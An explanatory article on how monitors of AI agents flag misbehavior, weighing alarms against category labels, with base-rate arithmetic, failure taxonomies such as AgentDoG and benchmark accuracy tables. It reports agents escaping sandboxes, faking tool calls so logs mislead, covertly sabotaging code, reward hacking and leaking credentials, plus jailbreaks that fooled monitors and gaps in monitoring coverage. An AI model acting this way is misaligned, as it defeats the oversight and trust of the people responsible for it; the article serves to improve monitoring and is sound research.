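# Should monitors of AI agents report categories of misbehavior or only raise alarms?

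## What is a monitor of AI agents, and what can it report?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The companies that build the most capable models now give agents a large part of their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering inside the company at any one time in August 2026 (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). People cannot read everything these agents do, so the companies run monitors. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads what an agent did and judges whether it is suspicious. Some monitors raise only an alarm, a yes-or-no output on whether something looks wrong. Others give a diagnosis, which also names the suspected category of misbehavior, such as sabotage or reward hacking.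 Whether the category is useful depends on who receives it and what they have to decide.

### One run, from action to response

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described failures it had seen while staff used a model trained for long tasks. One involved a coding agent working on NanoGPT, a public project for training small language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, discussed the case in a post on the disclosure. The agent had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the project's own instructions, which asked for a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, blocked outside access, so the agent spent an hour finding a hole in it and then opened the pull request. OpenAI paused access to the model after failures of this kind. It added monitoring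 of whole trajectories before restoring limited access, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A trajectory is the record of one agent run: instructions, actions, tool results and any visible reasoning.

Suppose the same run happened under that sort of monitoring. The system would save the agent's trajectory, and the monitor would read it soon afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public statements that this happens within about 30 minutes of the end of a conversation. The monitor could flag the agent for probing its sandbox for an hour and for then publishing something it had been told to keep on Slack.

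At both Anthropic and OpenAI, automated filtering settles far more flagged cases than human reviewers do. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Automated filtering and AI-written summaries reduce these to about 50 a week that people read, or one flag in 2,000. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the monitored platform handles 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a person reads about one in every one or two million. For OpenAI, they infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding trajectories were escalated for review.

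If the GitHub flag passes the filter, a reviewer decides whether the concern is real. Then someone has to respond, perhaps by halting the agent, revoking its access or taking down the pull request. OpenAI has published the timings for a different run, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after human review began, though one case cannot show whether that is typical.

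Monitors of this kind are one of several ways to detect misbehavior. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automated review of transcripts alongside informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, checks on pull requests, and security monitoring.

### Before the action or after it

The pipeline just described works offline, examining actions that the agent has already taken. A monitor can also check actions before they run. Anthropic built one that does this for its testing environments after Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when this classifier detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also checks actions before they run.

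OpenAI offers its customers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and that can stop a conversation. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already have finished by the time the monitor flags it, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

Blocking an action prevents the harm it would have caused. But a blocking monitor has to decide quickly, often about a single step, and Pistillo and colleagues note that such monitors generally stop only the individual action, which leaves the agent free to look for a way around. An offline monitor reviews actions too late to block them, but with much more context. In the GitHub run, for example, the agent opens a pull request, which is routine for a coding agent and looks suspicious only to a reader who has also seen the Slack instruction and the hour of probing.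 Any judgment about what *kind* of misbehavior took place relies on this wider context.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for AI monitors, measures two kinds of failure. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Recall is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor catches, or one minus the miss rate.

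None of these is the number a reviewer lives with. Reviewers see only flagged cases, and what matters to them is precision: of the cases in front of them, how many deserve the flag? Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common misbehavior is before the monitor has given any output. Bayes' rule connects them. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate. The probability that a flagged run really contains misbehavior is

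$$P(\text{misbehavior} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one in 10,000 runs contains misbehavior, a million runs include 100 bad ones. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. Even if its false alarm rate is only 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Reviewers then receive about 1,090 flags, of which 90 are real, so precision is about 8%. The monitor is good by most standards, but there are so many harmless runs that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false flags than real ones.

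Test results can hide this. Exactly half of the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench are misbehavior, because Yang and colleagues paired every bad example with a benign one. This pairing is a sensible way to measure misses and false alarms, but the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99.9% on such a set, and that figure would not apply to a company's real traffic.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the true rate can't be inferred from the number of flags. The example produces about 1.1 flags per thousand runs, which happens to fall in the range Anthropic reports. If misbehavior were ten times rarer, the same monitor would still produce about one flag per thousand runs, but its precision would fall below 1%. Dividing misbehavior into categories makes the problem harder because each category is rarer than misbehavior overall.

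So, as OpenAI tells customers in its documentation, a flag means that an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. But reviewers can also wrongly dismiss flags as false positives, as Anthropic found with some flags on flawed training environments, rather than on agent runs. The dismissals kept those environments in use for too long. People who mostly see false alarms may come to expect them.

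### What outsiders can check

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, examined offline monitoring pipelines at OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies it knew to have published anything on the subject. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff write to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot judge the pipelines' overall effectiveness from what the companies have made public.

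Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

A little arithmetic shows why the gap matters. For misbehavior to reach someone who acts on it, a monitor must cover the run, flag it, and pass it through the filter, and then a reviewer must take it seriously. If each of these four steps keeps 90% of the real cases that arrive, the pipeline as a whole keeps about 66%. A company that publishes only the monitor's own rate will publish 90%. GovAI accordingly asks for the missing terms:

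- the fraction of model outputs that monitors cover, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

It adds that synthetic attacks must resemble real ones, or the middle two numbers tell nobody very much.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from inside AI companies which suggests that the early steps do miss some of what agents do. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring missed calls to subagents (helper agents that an agent starts itself) and all traffic outside Claude Code, and basic jailbreaks (inputs written to get a model past its rules) reliably fooled the monitors. OpenAI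 had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the security tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, around 10% of agent activity was also missing from the transcripts, and the agents had learned to fake their tool calls, so the logged commands no longer matched what they had done.

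The companies have since disclosed more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, gives the fullest account of a pipeline. It describes four automated layers that run before any human responds: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of both companies have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies. But in November Pistillo and colleagues could find no published test of the human reviewers at either company. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarization and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.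 GovAI's complaint therefore still applies to human review, which is also the stage where a category would have to prove useful.

### What a monitor can put in a report

Reviewers are few and most flags are probably false, so the information that comes with a flag matters. The table lists monitor outputs from least to most detailed, with made-up values for the GitHub run.

| Output | For the GitHub run | Use to the recipient |
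|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (an alarm) | Suspicious | A reason to look |
| Suspicion score | 87 out of 100 | Ranking cases by how likely they are to be real |
| Severity grade | Medium | Ranking cases by the harm done or threatened |
| Category (a diagnosis) | Exfiltration | An idea of what kind of problem to look for |
| Written rationale with evidence | Ordered to use Slack only; escaped the sandbox; published on GitHub; the relevant commands quoted | An account to check against the record |

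The order is only rough because the outputs measure different things. A score estimates the probability of misbehavior, while a severity grade rates its harm. A monitor can give a very high score to the possibility that one agent skipped a trivial test and a low score to the possibility that another is copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the second case may well deserve attention first. Neither a score nor a severity grade identifies the kind of act.

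Working systems already use several of these kinds of report. Yang and colleagues tested monitors in two formats, one that gave only a verdict and one that also required quoted evidence of any misbehavior. OpenAI sends customers alerts that can include a category, and instructs them in its documentation to treat it as "a concern to investigate". The explanatory field in those alerts describes the category without describing the case, and is sometimes empty, so the alerts are close to a pure diagnosis, a label with little supporting information.

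Categories can also be created after the monitor's review. To find problems in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI has AI judges examine exchanges in which the user's mood worsened and reason about whether the model did anything misaligned. It then clusters the judges' written analyses to find common themes, so the judges don't have to choose from a fixed list of categories.

The same monitor can, then, both raise alarms and name categories. A developer could give every run a score that takes little compute, order the queue by severity, and ask for a category and a rationale only for the few cases left after filtering. The developer could also hide the category from the reviewer until the reviewer has formed a view, or use it only for monthly statistics. A category is worth including only if it adds something useful to the other information in the flag.

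### Four categories

Four labels are enough to show what a diagnosis might contain.

*Sabotage* is deliberately damaging work or systems that the agent was trusted with. In simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents covertly changed code, and some agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened downstream.

*Exfiltration* is moving data, credentials or model weights to a place where they are not allowed. For example, an agent might find a database password in a configuration file and send it to an outside server.

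*Reward hacking* is getting a good score or apparent success in a way the task-setter did not intend. Yang and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run fast. It computed the answer beforehand and stored it, so the program only appeared fast.

An *honest error* is a harmful or unauthorized act that results from a mistake about facts or instructions. For example, an agent told to delete old test files might delete a live folder with almost the same name, which could do as much damage as sabotage.

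The GitHub run does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The agent posted results to a public site against an explicit instruction, which fits exfiltration. It was also following a second, conflicting instruction, which suggests honest error. But it spent an hour breaking out of a sandbox, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. If it did so to complete the task as the project defined it, reward hacking is also a reasonable guess. A reviewer who opens this case may already have an alarm, a score of 87 and a severity grade of medium. What more would the reviewer learn from the label "exfiltration"?

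## What should a category describe: the act, its cause or the harm?

A reviewer who opens the GitHub run and sees the label "exfiltration" learns that the agent sent something where it was not allowed to go, but not why, or whether publishing the results harmed anyone. The other three example categories would not help much either, because the four describe different kinds of things.

Exfiltration describes an act, while honest error describes a cause that could lie behind anything from deleting a folder to leaking a password. Sabotage combines an act with an intention. Reward hacking combines a method, taking an unintended route, with an aim, getting a good score.

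Categories like these overlap. An agent that emails a customer file to the wrong address has committed both exfiltration and an honest error. An agent that disables a failing test so that its code will pass has hacked its reward and, because it did so on purpose, has also committed sabotage. Two monitors could agree on every fact about the misdirected email and still report different categories, one for what happened and the other for why. Anyone scoring them against a single correct answer would mark one of them wrong.

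Runs that deserve several labels are common, at least under stress. With no attacker involved, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing web page or a file the agent had no permission to read. Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 contained at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two such behaviors. In one run, an agent that could not open a file searched the machine until it found a log of administrator commands, and discovered that it had administrator rights. It then dumped the contents of its whole computing environment, including the secret in the file and the researchers' OpenAI access key. Jha and colleagues describe this run as specification gaming (a close relative of reward hacking), excessive reconnaissance and a leak. The run began with a permissions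 error, although an intruder might have left much the same evidence.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on systems of several cooperating agents, notes that most methods for tracing a failure still assume one cause and one effect, and calls for composite labels.

### The AgentDoG taxonomy

One way out is to split the question. AgentDoG is a family of small monitor models that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026. It reads a whole trajectory and judges it safe or unsafe. For an unsafe one, it also gives a diagnosis in three parts, which Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, define as follows:

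- **Risk source** is where the danger entered. There are eight categories, covering the user's input, the surroundings that the agent observes, outside tools, and the agent's own reasoning. One is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Another is corrupted tool feedback, meaning false or manipulated output from a tool.
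- **Failure mode** is what the agent did wrong. Nine of the 14 categories concern behavior, such as taking a high-stakes action without confirmation, giving the right tool the wrong parameters, or skipping a required step. The other five concern what the agent wrote, such as confidential information or instructions for a crime.
- **Real-world harm** is the consequence. The ten categories include harm to privacy, finances, health, reputation and the security of systems.

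The argument for this arrangement is that earlier lists mix causes with consequences. For example, they present prompt injection and unauthorized access as alternatives, but a single run can contain both, with the injection causing the access. A monitor that has to pick one will report only the cause or only the effect.

Splitting the question also takes fewer labels. The scheme's 32 labels (8 + 14 + 10) combine in 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 ways, so a flat list that drew the same distinctions would need 1,120 entries, though many would describe combinations that never happen.

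The three parts can overlap. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorized access as a harm in its introduction and as a kind of agent behavior in its chapter on the taxonomy. Both readings are reasonable, since opening someone's records without permission is an act that already harms that person. If a scheme's designers can place one term in two dimensions, monitors and reviewers will do so too, unless the definitions include rules for such cases.

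### One run under both schemes

Suppose a company asks an agent for a weekly sales report. The database rejects the agent's request with an authorization error. The agent searches the project folder, finds a colleague's database password in a configuration file and writes a script that logs in with it. The script has to run every Monday, so the agent uploads it, password included, to an outside service that runs code on a schedule, and the report arrives on time.

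Several of the four categories in the flat list could apply. Exfiltration fits because a credential left the company. Reward hacking also fits, since the agent succeeded by a route that nobody intended. Honest error is possible if the agent assumed that a password in a shared folder was meant for it. Only sabotage looks unlikely, because nothing broke. A monitor that can report only one label has to leave out most of this. A reviewer who sees "exfiltration" may picture a theft, while one who sees "honest error" may not realize that a working password is on someone else's server.

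AgentDoG's scheme has a place for each of these facts:

| Question | What the record shows | AgentDoG label |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the danger enter? | The error was genuine and nobody attacked; the agent chose to look for a way around | Inherent agent or LLM failures |
| What did the agent do wrong? | It used a colleague's password without asking | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| What harm followed? | An outside server now holds a working password | Security and system integrity harm |

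Labelers no longer have to choose between the cause and the consequence, but they still have to choose within each dimension. The agent did two things wrong, using the password and uploading it, and AgentDoG allows only one failure mode. Its developers instructed the four AI models that labeled the test set to output exactly one category per dimension.

One of their published cases shows what this can miss. A user asked an agent to find the most active member of a company's online group and congratulate that person on WhatsApp. A tool returned a hidden command to forward material to an unknown number. The agent noted the command and declined to follow it, but later set out to send screenshots to an unverified number and then congratulated the wrong person. The official harm label is "functional and opportunity harm", roughly a failure to do the job properly. That label covers the mistaken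 congratulations but leaves out the screenshots, which look more like a privacy problem.

Allowing several labels in each dimension would fix this, if each label has its own evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes this approach to failed debates between AI models, on the grounds that they often have more than one cause. However, reports would be longer, and the category counts would add up to more than the number of cases.

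A bigger gap, for a developer watching its own agents, is that AgentDoG has no category for intention. Seven of its eight risk sources lie outside the agent, and the eighth covers everything internal, from hallucination and poor reasoning to "misalignment with task intent". An agent that misunderstood its permissions and an agent that deliberately planted a password on an outside server would therefore get the same risk source, and quite possibly the same three labels. This hardly matters to someone who mainly fears attacks on agents, but a developer worried about misaligned agents probably cares most about the difference between sabotage and honest error. A monitor built for that developer would need a separate field for intention, which is much harder to read from a log than an act is.

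### New kinds of agent, new categories

In May the same laboratory revised its January categories for two widely used agents, OpenClaw and Codex. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that works across a user's applications and message channels and remembers things between sessions, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the three dimensions but changed the categories inside them. Risk sources grew from 8 to 15 and failure modes from 14 to 21, but harms only from 10 to 11. It makes sense that harms changed least, because a new kind of agent brings new sources of risk and new ways to fail, but the people and systems it can harm are much the same as before.

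Some of the additions cover behavior that the old scheme described badly. Suppose an OpenClaw agent posts a file in the wrong chat channel. The nearest January label is probably unauthorized information disclosure, which suggests that the agent revealed something it should have kept secret. But the agent was supposed to share the file and only got the destination wrong. A team that relied on the old label might tighten the rules on confidential content without fixing the routing fault. Its monthly figures would also show a growing secrecy problem that it did not have. The revised scheme has a category for sending things to the wrong channel or recipient. *AgentDoG 1.5* explains that it adds categories because the closest existing label may be misleading.

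Other changes kept a category's name but adjusted its scope. In January, unauthorized disclosure was one of the failures that happen in the agent's own text, without tools. For coding agents, the revision extends it to secrets in repositories, credential files and logs. The upload in the sales example therefore did not really count as disclosure in January but arguably did by May.

How much of each kind of change a scheme needs depends on the agent. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the taxonomy to build test sets for the two agents. For OpenClaw they mostly added categories, because the original scheme had no good place for problems such as confusion over who sent an instruction. For Codex they added only four categories and reinterpreted many existing ones. The category for corrupted tool feedback,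 for instance, now included misleading results from software tests.

Keeping the three dimensions fixed lets researchers keep comparing results by dimension, but it does not make the individual categories comparable. If a company moves from chat assistants to coding agents and its count of disclosures doubles, the agents may be leaking more information, or "disclosure" may now cover more kinds of behavior. Anyone who tracks such counts over time has to record which version of the definitions each count is based on.

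### Schemes with other purposes

AgentDoG's developers used its categories to make training data before any monitor used them. They drew one category from each dimension at random and had AI models write a trajectory to match, which produced more than 100,000 examples. Categories used this way should cover the possible failures evenly. A reviewer doesn't need even coverage and would be better off with fine distinctions among the cases that actually occur.

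Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a taxonomy for security professionals and machine learning engineers who are designing systems. It separates failures that are new with agents, such as impersonating an agent, from older ones that agents make worse, such as planting false material in a system's memory. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories in June, after its red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) had spent 12 months testing deployed agents. The taxonomy works well as a checklist of what to defend against before launch, but whether a type of failure is new or old matters little to a reviewer with one flagged run. The taxonomy is also less useful when an agent goes wrong unprompted, because most of Microsoft's examples are things that an attacker does to an agent.

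Engineers repairing a system need to know which part of it failed. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a scheme for them in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, using 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 found on GitHub. The scheme codes each failure by who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of the work, and the capability involved. They illustrate it with a failed call to an outside tool. If the agent made up a parameter, the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the service was down, the fault is outside the agent. If the service returned unusable output and the agent failed to check it, the responsibility is mixed. The symptom is nearly the same in all three cases, but different people have to fix it.

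The agent was not primarily responsible for 47.5% of the GitHub failures. These failures were mostly breakdowns rather than misbehavior, so the figure does not apply to flagged runs, though the question of responsibility still does. In the GitHub run, the agent did not cause the conflict between the two instructions, and none of the four example categories can record that.

### How many categories?

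Narrower categories can give a responder more information. "Exfiltration of credentials" is more useful than "exfiltration" because someone can then change the credentials. But splitting a category leaves fewer examples in each new one.

Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 flagged cases a week. If these were spread evenly, a system with four categories would get about a dozen cases in each, while one with the 65 failure types that Li and colleagues use would get less than one in each. But in the GitHub data, three of the 65 types account for 570 of the 1,196 failures, and the other 62 average about ten each. Ten examples are too few to test a monitor on, because a monitor that labels seven of them correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The least tested labels may therefore be the most important ones, since rare categories sometimes matter most.

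The borders between categories also get blurrier. TRAIL, a test set of agent failures with more than 20 categories, includes both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) point out that the two definitions describe the same thing. In one case they found, an agent skipped a search it was supposed to run, and TRAIL gives this one omission both labels, with high impact under one and medium under the other. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools and was competing on this test set, so they had a reason to look for faults in it, but anyone can compare the definitions.

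A long list can be clearer than this. In a pilot, the coders in Li and colleagues' study agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then revised their definitions and added rules for borderline cases. When a second person independently labeled 150 of the GitHub failures, kappa was 0.71 for responsibility, which has three options, and 0.65 for type, which has 65. Kappa values for lists of such different lengths are only roughly comparable, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in length would suggest. Good rules for borderline cases seem to have improved agreement more than a short list would have.

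AI monitors may still be less accurate when choosing from longer lists of categories. AgentDoG's models were most accurate on risk source, which has the fewest categories, and least accurate on failure mode, which has the most.

A sensible rule for a monitor is to separate two categories only if the recipient would respond to them differently. Li and colleagues followed a similar rule. They merged labels that named the same mechanism, and separated failures that looked alike only when they differed in cause, in the signs that reveal them, or in the remedy. Nested categories also help, because a monitor can report "exfiltration" when the record supports only that, and add "of credentials" when it can point to the password in the record.

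### The case for "unknown"

A monitor that must always choose a category from a list will produce a confident-looking label even when it has no basis for one. An "unknown" option prevents this, but it should distinguish cases where the record has too little evidence to choose between known categories from cases where no category describes the behavior. More investigation can resolve the first kind, while the second is a reason to change the list.

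Even careful human labelers often have insufficient evidence. Li and colleagues used a general code for cases where responsibility was clear but the details were not. The general code for failures outside the agent was the third most frequent type in their GitHub data, at 6.4%. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach to disputed facts. If two systems give conflicting information about whether a package was shipped, reviewers can mark the case "contested" without deciding whether the agent failed.

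Behavior outside the list looks rarer. Jha and colleagues let their AI grader flag any safety-relevant act that their 13 categories did not cover. It flagged such acts in 0.05% of pilot runs, and experts who checked those flags found nothing new. But the categories came from the same kind of runs the grader was reading, so it was unlikely to find new behavior. The 15 categories that AgentDoG gained in four months are a better guide to what happens when a new kind of agent arrives.

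Monitors can overuse "unknown", since it is always the easiest choice. Requiring the monitor to explain what is missing would help, and so would having a person periodically read the unknown cases. But removing the option does not remove the cases that fit no other category. AgentDoG has no "unknown", but its definition of functional and opportunity harm includes flawed conclusions "not captured by other harm categories", so some of these cases are put there under a name that doesn't show they fit nowhere else.

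If the act, harm and cause have separate fields, a monitor can mark one "unknown" and still fill in the others. For the GitHub run, it could report the act as publishing results on a forbidden site after escaping a sandbox, the harm as unwanted disclosure of medium severity, and the cause as unknown, with the two conflicting instructions quoted.

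## How accurately can monitors name the kind of misbehavior?

So far, monitors often put runs in the wrong categories, which makes even good definitions of little use. Much of the evidence comes from ATBench, a test set that the Shanghai laboratory behind AgentDoG uses to compare its monitors with other models.

### Detection and diagnosis on ATBench

The January 2026 version has 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe, with about nine turns each. In one test, a model reads each trajectory and answers "safe" or "unsafe". In another, it reads the 250 unsafe trajectories with AgentDoG's list of categories and picks one risk source, one failure mode and one real-world harm. *AgentDoG* gives these accuracies for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and for the laboratory's own models with 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by comparison:

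| Question | Options | Random guessing | GPT-5.2 | AgentDoG 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe? | 2 | 50% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Risk source | 8 | 12.5% | 41.6% | 82.0% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 7.1% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 10% | 30.8% | 58.4% |

(The last column combines two models, because the laboratory trained one for verdicts and another for diagnoses.)

GPT-5.2 caught 244 of the 250 unsafe runs but named the right failure mode in only 51. It did about three times as well as random guessing in every dimension, so its low score on failure modes is probably due in part to the longer list of options. AgentDoG did much better, but it named the right failure mode in only 32.4% of runs, so all three of its labels can be right in at most that share.

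These conditions are also favorable because every run in the diagnosis test was unsafe. In use, a monitor would label its false alarms too, and no category is correct for a harmless run. In the earlier example, where 90 of the 1,090 flags were real, a monitor as accurate as GPT-5.2 would attach the right risk source to about 37 flags.

### A harder test with the same name

In May the laboratory published results on a larger ATBench, with 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. *AgentDoG 1.5* includes these accuracies:

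| Model | Safe or unsafe? | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 29.5% | 12.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| AgentDoG 1.0, 4B | 64.0% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 18.4% | 44.9% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 72.4% | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B unified | 78.4% | 24.1% | 9.5% | 28.4% |

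These figures aren't comparable with January's because the test changed. GPT-5.2 scored 21 points lower on the yes-or-no question in the second table, although the model was the same. *ATBench* (2026) describes a construction process with paired safe and unsafe runs, long contexts in which the danger takes effect only after a delay, and a human audit of every case. Comparing GPT-5.2's January score on risk source (41.6%) with GPT-5.4's May score (33.6%) would suggest that OpenAI's newer model is worse at diagnosis, but on the same test it scores slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on every measure.

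The old AgentDoG model's accuracy on risk source fell by 35 points, while GPT-5.2's fell by 12. The laboratory had made the January test with the same process it used for AgentDoG's training data, changing only the set of tools. Some of AgentDoG's lead in January therefore probably came from familiarity with that process.

The May table also shows that one monitor can be better than another at detecting unsafe runs but worse at naming the risk source. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether runs were safe more accurately than GPT-5.4 but named the risk source about half as often. The smallest AgentDoG model was not much better than chance at spotting unsafe runs, but it named risk sources almost twice as often as GPT-5.4. A developer who picks a monitor for its detection score may therefore get poor labels.

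A few scores are too low for ignorance alone to explain. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, correctly named the failure mode in 3.6% of runs and the harm in 6.8%, which is worse than random guessing. It may have systematically misread some categories or given answers that the scoring program could not parse. *AgentDoG 1.5* offers some support for the second explanation. It excludes two smaller Qwen models from a related comparison because too few of their answers had the required format.

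### How far to trust the scores

All of these runs are synthetic, like AgentDoG's training data, and the laboratory aimed for a balanced mix of categories in the January set. Real failures are much less balanced. In Li and colleagues' GitHub data, a few types dominated. A monitor's accuracy on real traffic would therefore depend mostly on how well it handles a few common categories, which ATBench weights no more than the others.

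The official labels are a bigger worry. For the January set, four AI models each assigned a label in every dimension. The majority label became the official one, and people settled ties. When the laboratory tested three of those models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ-32B, they picked the official failure mode in only 20.4%, 17.6% and 14.4% of runs, respectively, even though they had helped choose the labels.

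Those numbers don't fit a simple vote. Even if the fourth voter, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the official label every time, the average run would have only about 1.5 matching votes (0.204 + 0.176 + 0.144 + 1), and a label needs at least two to win. So either people decided many of the failure modes, or the models changed their answers between the vote and the test. The models could have changed their answers because the prompts for the vote also included definitions of the agent's tools. Either way, the failure modes look hard to tell apart.

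Human checking would not necessarily have fixed this. Annotators reviewed every "hard" case but only a fifth of the "easy" ones. A case counted as easy if all four models agreed on whether it was safe, even if they disagreed completely about the failure mode.

Training seems to have taught AgentDoG where the boundaries between categories lie in this particular scheme. The 1.5 models learned from about 1,000 examples for which GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning. For diagnosis, the laboratory then used reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each correct label. The 4B model ended up naming the risk source correctly more than twice as often as GPT-5.4. It probably learned which of several reasonable labels the laboratory would pick, since such a small model is unlikely to understand agent runs better than GPT-5.4 does. General-purpose models might close some of the gap if their prompts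 included worked examples and rules for borderline cases.

That can't be the full explanation, since AgentDoG 1.5 still got the failure mode wrong in 72.5% of runs after training for exactly this task. Some runs fit more than one failure mode. When an agent used a colleague's password to finish its sales report, its failure could be an over-privileged action, flawed planning (it did not foresee an obvious risk) or the misuse of a harmless tool in the wrong context. A monitor could therefore pick the "wrong" label without misunderstanding the run. To separate this problem from real mistakes, one would need to know how often two human experts choose the same failure mode for the same run, which *AgentDoG* does not report.

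The laboratory's newest version, *AgentDoG2* (November 2026), may reduce the ambiguity. It introduces a test set, ATBench-Pro. The developers generated its runs from 56 narrower risk sources and 50 narrower failure modes, each defined with trigger conditions and boundaries. Human experts audited the labels. But the runs are still synthetic, and each unsafe run still gets a single primary label per dimension.

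### Does asking for a category help detection?

A monitor that has to name a category of misbehavior might leave out a vague suspicion that fits none. It might also search for something to report so that it can fill in the category. There is some evidence for both effects.

The laboratory trained the unified model in the May table to give both verdicts and diagnoses. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 78.4%, against 72.4% for the version with separate models, even though its diagnoses were poor. *AgentDoG 1.5* calls this gain a bonus effect and suggests that learning to identify the source, failure and harm gives the model a useful intermediate step. The developers said they had not tuned the unified model for diagnosis because of limited resources.

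The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the false alarm rate fell from about 35% to 19%, while the miss rate rose from about 20% to 24%. On R-Judge, an older test set, the unified model was slightly less accurate than the separate one, and its miss rate doubled from about 6% to 12%. Training on diagnosis seems to have made the model less likely to raise an alarm, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. The change would help a reviewer with a long queue, but it is less attractive to someone mainly worried about missing sabotage.

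Asking an existing monitor for a diagnosis, without retraining it, had nearly the opposite effect. On AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that requested only a verdict with one that also requested a category, a severity grade and exact quotations as evidence. They published detailed results for four models, all of them now old:

| Monitor | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with diagnosis | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with diagnosis |
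|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors missed less misbehavior when they had to give a diagnosis, but three of them raised many more false alarms. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, raised fewer. Half of the test cases are misbehavior, so the overall error rate is the average of the two error rates, and it rose for the other three. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking monitors for evidence encourages them to over-interpret, especially when a text contains passages that are easy to quote.

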